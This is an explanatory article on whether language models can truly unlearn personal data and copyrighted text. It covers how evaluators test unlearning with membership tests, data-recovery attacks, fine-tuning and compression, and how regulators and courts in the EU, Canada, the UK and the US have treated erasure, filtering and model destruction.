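| Text collection | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On BookMIA, the test rejected a real deletion. The Llama model had trained on neither record in each pair, yet the scores ranked the two records the same way in about 88% of pairs.

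The cause seems to be BookMIA's labels, which mark whether a text was probably in a model's original pretraining data. All 1,000 fine-tuning records came from the "probably yes" group, and the comparison records came from the "probably no" group, which contains different books. After fine-tuning on 800 excerpts from the first group, the model responded differently to the two groups of books, whether or not it had been trained on a particular excerpt. The AUC was about 0.46 before fine-tuning, so checking only the original model would not have revealed the problem.

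Gulati and Wunder then replaced the comparison group with unused excerpts from the same group as the forgotten ones. For the Qwen model, the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this comparison only after seeing the first result, and only for one model, so it doesn't prove that every test with BookMIA fails. But the same thing could easily happen with the man's post. If the company compares it with posts from another forum, the test may detect the difference between the forums.

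### Passing several tests at once

An AUC near 0.5 is not enough either, because a badly damaged model finds all text equally strange. Gulati and Wunder therefore required an unlearned model to meet four conditions together:

- The AUC lies between 0.45 and 0.55, on a comparison that the retrained model has already passed.
- The loss on the forget set has risen at least half as much as retraining would raise it, while the loss on the retain set has changed by no more than a fifth of that amount.
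- Perplexity, another measure of prediction error, has risen by no more than 10% on the retained records and on separate test records.
- The training run finished without numerical failure.

The second condition uses the ratio

$$\mathrm{TSF}(P)=\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P)-L_{\text{original}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(D_f)-L_{\text{original}}(D_f)}$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $D_f$ is the forget set, $P$ is either the forget set or the retain set, and "original" means the fine-tuned model before unlearning. If retraining raises the loss on the forget set from 2.0 to 3.0, an unlearning method has to raise it to at least 2.5 and may change the loss on the retain set by at most 0.2.

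The three heuristic methods tested were gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, negative preference optimisation and SCRUB. On the valid comparison, ArxivMIA with the Llama model, the retrained model met all the conditions in all three runs, but none of the tested settings of the heuristic methods did. In one series, four of the seven gradient ascent strengths tested gave an average AUC within the accepted range. A company relying on the membership test alone could have reported these four as successes, even though perplexity on the retained records had risen to between 13 times and 49 million times its earlier level.

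A model's loss on the forget set can change even when nothing has been deleted. When Gulati and Wunder gave a model a routine update on 200 new records, that loss moved 13% as far as retraining moved it on ArxivMIA and 6% as far on BookMIA. A company that had only updated its model could wrongly present a small shift like this as evidence of forgetting.

The results cover two small models, and the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters. Each method ran for at most 100 training steps, and some might pass with other settings. The thresholds are practical choices. Even when a score is near chance, a stronger attack might still find something.

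The test requires retraining, which seems to make it pointless, since a company that can retrain a model can just use the retrained one. Gulati and Wunder reply that the company would need only a few retraining runs to validate the test, and could then use it to check cheaper methods for later deletion requests. But passing a finite list of tests can't prove what a model was trained on.

### Evidence for the person who asked

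None of this gives the man anything he can check himself. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that the company compare the model before and after unlearning. If the probability the model assigns to his post has fallen sharply while the probability of other people's posts has barely changed, the company can show him the difference.

Eleven methods were tested on the TOFU benchmark for this kind of evidence, forgetting, performance on retained data and resistance to membership tests, and none passed all four. Eight produced the evidence, but only one of those preserved the model's performance on the retained data, and it failed the membership test.

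Their remedy brought the evidence and the resistance to membership tests up to the level of a retrained model for every method. It trains some of the models further to widen the difference in probability, then drafts each answer with the *original* model and rejects drafts that resemble the forgotten data. This may protect users well, but it is suppression, because the company keeps running the parameters trained on the post. Evidence that a company can manufacture in this way is weak proof of removal. The company also makes the calculation itself, so the man would have to trust it unless an outside auditor had access to both models.

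Comparing the two versions also creates a privacy risk. Gulati and Wunder found that someone holding both could rank deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly, even after proper retraining, with an AUC above 0.99 for the two best detectors. If only about one record in a hundred had been deleted, they estimate that between 37% and 79% of the records these detectors flagged would have been deleted. An insider could therefore still learn a good deal about who had asked for erasure.

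### Recovering personal data and copyrighted text

A more demanding test is to try to get the data back. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, until both could repeat all these details, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove selected ones.

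After one form of gradient ascent, the 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting. With full access to the model, the researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcode information. Another method trained the model to refuse, and its forgetting score for years of birth fell from 82% to 3% when the researchers looked past the refusals. When they tried the same recovery on a model that had never trained on these details, they got essentially nothing beyond chance. This control makes the study convincing because it shows that the recovery method wasn't just good at guessing. However, the postcode test covered only five people, so the exact postcode percentage means little.

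Negative preference optimisation did better. The model forgot less at first, with a score of 55% for years of birth, but the simple recovery attempts made little difference. A broader search for postcodes and insurance numbers still beat random guessing, so the model retained some trace of them. These attacks need access to the model's internal probabilities, which is available to anyone who downloads published parameters but not to an ordinary chatbot user.

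For copyrighted text, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes models in two languages that were fine-tuned on literary works and then made to unlearn some of them with negative preference optimisation. After unlearning, the models' output was less similar to those works and no longer counted as nearly identical to the forgotten passages. But it was still more similar to them than the models' output before fine-tuning. Similarity to the works the models were supposed to keep also fell by about as much.

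### Fine-tuning and compression

Companies often fine-tune their models, and this can accidentally undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then fine-tuned it on newly written descriptions of the characters. The model began to produce the forgotten text again. The paper's own analysis suggests that similar sentence structure is an important cause, so fine-tuning can bring back a passage even when the new text doesn't contain it.

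Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured how quickly such recovery happens. One method reduced a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the strength of the unlearning. A single round of fine-tuning brought it back to about 77%. But the fine-tuning data was the forget set itself, and a model that had never seen that data would also have learned something from it. Recovery was slower with other data. The researchers also found one case in which the forgetting seemed both targeted and permanent.

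Feng and colleagues make this objection to recovery tests in general. A specially optimised prompt raised a model's score on a biology test from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the model had not undergone unlearning. The prompt itself must have helped the model answer, so a similar rise in an unlearned model would not prove that the knowledge had survived. Results also depended on the form of the answer. With another such prompt, an unlearned model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time, but it was right only 26.3% of the time when it had to write out the answer.

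The objection doesn't undermine every recovery result. In an earlier experiment that Feng and colleagues cite, unlearning had reduced a model's score on the biology test from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on just five retained examples raised it to 62.4%. Five examples can hardly teach the answers to more than a thousand questions. A fair test would be to fine-tune a retrained model in the same way and compare how quickly the two models learn the information. Dorna and colleagues did this on TOFU and found that many unlearned models learned it faster than the retrained one, which suggests that they had kept some of it.

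Compression can also bring data back. Developers often store each parameter with fewer digits so that a model costs less to run, which is called quantisation. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can reverse unlearning. Suppose the compressed format rounds each parameter to the nearest multiple of 0.125. If unlearning has moved a parameter from 0.30 to 0.31, both values round to 0.25 and the change disappears. When this happens to enough parameters, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that quantisation can partly restore forgotten content in language models.

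Several newer results are more favourable:

- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested a new method on MUSE after compression to 4 bits per parameter. For the news articles, the score for reproducing text rose by 4.7 points to 5.8 out of 100, and the score for knowing the facts rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. For the books, neither score rose.
- *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits with its own method, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability.
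- In Hu and colleagues' tests with invented personal data, compression alone recovered little.

So compression looks like a problem that better methods can largely avoid. But a company that compresses its model before release should test the compressed version, since that is the one people will use. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that tests on one version of a model don't show that the information will still be gone after later updates.

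### Data from pretraining

Most of these experiments fine-tune a finished model on known records and then try to remove them. The man's post was probably in the pretraining data, the huge collection from which the model first learned language. That makes it much harder to get evidence that the model has forgotten the post.

To repeat Gulati and Wunder's test, an auditor would need to know exactly which records were used in training and be able to train again without them. Outsiders usually lack the data, and retraining is so expensive that evaluators rely on indirect measures, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

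A suitable comparison group is also hard to find. An auditor would need posts that resemble the man's in subject, style and date but were not in the model's training data, and a company that copied most of the forum may have none left. Even with a good comparison group, the retrained model would be an unreliable reference if the company had missed any copy of the post.

Planting artificial examples before pretraining avoids some of these problems. Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk did this with a model of 2.7 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words). *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tests whether unlearning can remove what their model memorised of individual examples. Because the researchers chose the examples, they know exactly what the model saw. A company could do the same with its next model and publish how well its unlearning method removes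 the planted examples. But it would have to plant them before training, and success with them would not show that the method had removed a real post with an unknown number of copies.

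## What have regulators and courts required and accepted?

If a company says it can't delete the man's forum post from its model, a regulator first has to decide whether the model contains his personal data. If it doesn't, he can still ask the company to delete the post from its training dataset, but there is nothing to erase from the model. Judges in copyright cases similarly have to decide whether a model's parameters contain a copy of a song or photograph, or only patterns learned from it.

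### When does a model contain personal data?

In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, whether an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not automatically anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, so regulators have to assess each model separately.

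Under the GDPR, information is anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB applies this test to AI models. It considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the parameters or obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

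The assessment depends on who can access the model and how much time and money an attack would take. A model that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download. A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice can't pass, because its purpose is to reproduce that person's data.

An output filter can help with only half of this test, because it may stop users from obtaining personal data through questions but, as the EDPB notes, may do nothing against direct extraction. The company also has to document its case, and the regulator can find that it has failed to show compliance if the documents aren't convincing. Good test results are evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

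Companies have a strong reason to want their models to count as anonymous, because the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. Unlearning might help a model qualify by reducing what it has memorised. But removing one person's data does little to make a model anonymous if it can still reproduce other people's.

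### What regulators can order

In May 2024, the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. The taskforce also noted that OpenAI suggested erasure to people when it could not correct false information about them. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* takes this to mean that people couldn't get the information corrected but could stop ChatGPT from generating it again. If so, the erasure OpenAI offered was suppression.

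According to Opinion 28/2024, if a model was built on unlawfully processed data, a regulator may impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that erasure is not possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided this is proportionate. A regulator can also order erasure when nobody has requested it.

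When regulators choose a remedy, they may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider what the company could do itself, such as retraining the model. So technical difficulty doesn't excuse a breach, but it can lead regulators not to impose the harshest order.

The EDPB mentions unlearning by name when it discusses "legitimate interests", the legal basis that companies usually rely on to scrape the web. These companies must show that people's rights don't outweigh their interests, and extra safeguards can change the outcome of this test. One of the EDPB's examples is to let people report personal data that a model has memorised, so that the company can assess unlearning techniques in response. Another is to use techniques after training that attempt to "remove or suppress"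 personal data. The EDPB stresses that such safeguards differ from measures the law requires anyway. It does not say that using them would satisfy a request for erasure.

### Does the search-engine analogy hold?

Companies that prefer filters can point to the EU's rulings on search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. The EU's Court of Justice held that Google might have to remove those links from the results for his name even if the newspaper lawfully kept the notices online. In *GC and Others* (2019), the court applied the rules on sensitive data, such as health information, to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine could check a page when someone complained instead of checking the whole web in advance.

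In July 2026 the EDPB extended this reasoning to AI training in draft guidelines open for comment until 30 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on draft guidelines on web scraping* (2026). Under the draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), *GC and Others* "can be relevant" when a company's scraper incidentally collects some sensitive data. The company would have to take measures against both collecting and spreading such data, and check whether the court's reasoning fitted its own case.

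*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary published on Privacy World, the blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, disputes the analogy. It argues that the court could be flexible with search engines because delisting undoes the harm to a particular person, who can verify the result. According to the commentary, the draft accepts that nobody can currently truly delete personal data from a trained model. The commentary also argues that filters should not count in a company's favour when regulators weigh its interests against people's rights, because the data remains in the parameters.

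That last argument goes too far, since the man is better off if the chatbot stops telling people about his illness. Delisting is also a form of suppression, because the original page stays online and can still appear in searches that don't use the person's name.

But filtering a chatbot's answers differs from delisting in two ways. Someone can check a delisting by searching for their name, whereas a chatbot might reveal the man's illness in answer to many different questions, including some that never name him. The newspaper in *Google Spain* also had its own right to keep publishing, which deletion at the source would have overridden, but an AI company that collected the man's post and trained on it is responsible for its own copy. The rulings therefore give some support to using filters for sensitive data collected by accident, but much less to keeping a memorised post in the parameters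 indefinitely.

### What OpenAI does when someone asks

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which handles cross-border complaints about OpenAI in the EU, dealt with a complaint that began in the Netherlands. In June 2023, the complainant asked for a copy of all their personal data used in training, and later objected to that use. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. OpenAI said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find everything about the person.

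OpenAI searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified data from future training and not to train on content from their account. The regulator then asked whether the complainant was satisfied, received no answer, and treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. It did not rule on whether filtering data from future training is enough when a model has already been trained on it.

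Canada's federal privacy regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta examined OpenAI's practice much more closely and published their joint findings in May 2026. The full text, available from the Alberta regulator (OIPC), explains how OpenAI handled requests about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI first checked whether the information related uniquely to the person asking, usually through an email address or telephone number. If the person wanted a correction, it then tested whether the model produced the disputed statement. If the statement was false, OpenAI might try to fine-tune the model. If that didn't work, it put the person's verified details, such as their name, on a blocklist and filtered both questions and answers.

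In response to a deletion request, OpenAI blocked the verified information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers and filtered it out of future training data. It told the regulators that "reverse-training" a model was not currently feasible, because nobody can isolate one record's effect on the parameters after training.

The man with the forum post might not even get a filter. If he has a common name and his post contains no email address or phone number, OpenAI might be unable to verify that the post is his. If he is a public figure, OpenAI might refuse because the public has an interest in the information. OpenAI generally judged whether someone was a public figure by whether they had a Wikipedia page.

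### Canada's request to "untrain" the models

The regulators found that OpenAI had failed to let people correct and delete their data. They accepted that blocking might be the only workable alternative to correction. They objected mainly that OpenAI would not block information it could not tie to the person asking, even though it had collected that information without a lawful basis. OpenAI also gave no figures on how often it managed to verify a request.

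The regulators recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models so that they no longer used or disclosed Canadians' personal information collected without consent. If OpenAI considered this impossible, it had to show why. In either case, it was not to use that information to train new models. They also recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, including discussion forums.

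OpenAI disagreed with the findings, and the commitments it made did not include untraining anything. The federal regulator nevertheless considered the complaint "conditionally resolved". On correction and deletion, it relied mainly on these measures:

- OpenAI now uses a tool that detects and masks personal details, such as names and telephone numbers, in training data. It still keeps the unfiltered originals.
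- It can block a particular detail about a public figure without blocking everything else about them.
- When someone has asked for a correction, it can prompt ChatGPT to search the web for current information about them.
- It trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about individuals.

OpenAI had also retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and told the regulators that its current models were not built on them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the federal regulator, believed the measures would greatly reduce the remaining risk of harm, according to its *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*.

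The federal regulator had asked for removal but accepted suppression and better filtering of future training data. This is an understandable practical compromise, especially since the old models were no longer in use. But masking can fail in the same way as a list of blocked names, because the man's post might still identify him by his town and job.

British Columbia and Alberta left the complaint unresolved because their laws set stricter and more specific rules on consent. They found that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data in its models, and could not obtain it. Quebec accepted the measures on correction and deletion, but found that the problems with consent and data retention remained.

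The objection in British Columbia and Alberta applies to everyone whose data OpenAI scraped without consent, so unlearning one person's data on request would not remove it. OpenAI would have to remove all of those people's data, which would come close to training a new model on different data.

Canada's recommendation appears to be the most direct request for unlearning by any regulator. As of December 2026, no authority appears to have issued a binding order for unlearning by name, or to have accepted it as enough to satisfy a deletion request.

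### Other cases in Europe

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to get European regulators to address the data that remains inside a model. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without blocking everything about him. But by the time of the Canadian findings, OpenAI said it could block single details.

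The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. The false story included correct details about his family and home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating it after OpenAI added web search, but noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. Such fine-tuning would be heuristic unlearning, so even a successful complaint would not guarantee that the model no longer contained the false information.

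Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A court annulled the fine in March 2026. The case concerned OpenAI's original conduct more than whether a particular deletion method worked, so it would have provided little guidance on unlearning even if the court had upheld the fine.

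In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asked companies and others how people could exercise their rights over generative models. Developers mostly replied that retraining a model to erase someone's data would be impractical or impossible, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. They wanted to handle erasure in the finished application, particularly with output filters.

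On 8 October 2026 the regulator announced that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. The promises included better ways for people to exercise their rights. The regulator also published expectations for developers, which Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, says are broadly in line with the EU's guidance but differ in practical detail. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the regulator still regards removing someone's details from a trained model as an open problem.

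### Does a model contain copies of works?

Two courts ruled differently on copyright within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely unchanged in response to simple questions. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, because such long and distinctive texts could not have appeared by chance.

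The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. Storing the lyrics only as numbers still counted, because a user could make them readable with a prompt. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copying works in order to analyse them, and storing whole lyrics in a model goes beyond analysis.

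Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The court still had to decide whether Stability brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the model available there.

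The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not one, because its parameters had never stored the photographs. In her view, the parameters were the product of patterns learned in training. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The courts disagreed partly because the facts differed. The Munich court had nine texts that users could retrieve almost word for word, while the London judge worked from evidence that the model did not store Getty's images. The law also differed, since the London case depended on the meaning of "infringing copy" in a British statute. The rulings therefore don't establish that German law treats every model as a collection of copies, or that a model can never contain a copy under English law.

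If the Munich court is right, an output filter would not end the infringement, because the unlawful copy would still be in the parameters. OpenAI would have to retrain the model or change it until nobody could retrieve the lyrics. Heuristic unlearning might achieve this even without proof that it had removed all influence of the songs, since the court objected only to a retrievable copy. On the London judge's reasoning, a model that stores no copies needs no unlearning for this purpose, and filters may deal with any infringing output. Getty, for example, dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts.

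### Takedowns and model destruction in the United States

The US notice-and-takedown rules don't readily apply to a company's own model, because they cover material that users store on an online service, and the company creates the model's parameters itself. The rules might apply when someone uploads a model to a hosting website, but the site could only take down the whole file, even if the notice concerned a single song.

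US copyright disputes have led to output filters and the deletion of datasets. Music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to maintain its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. These safeguards suppress the lyrics in outputs, and the agreement left open whether Anthropic could train on them. In a separate case, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded. The settlement did not require it to destroy any models.

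US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether they could order the destruction of a model would depend on whether the model contains copies of the works it was trained on, a question on which courts in Munich and London disagreed.

The clearest US orders to destroy models come from consumer protection cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete those pictures, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

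Destroying a model ends the data's influence on it without unlearning. But the FTC used this remedy against companies it accused of obtaining or using data improperly, and their models were far smaller than today's chatbots. Ordering a company to destroy a leading language model because of one person's request would be very hard to justify as proportionate when millions of people use the model and the company could at least block the information.
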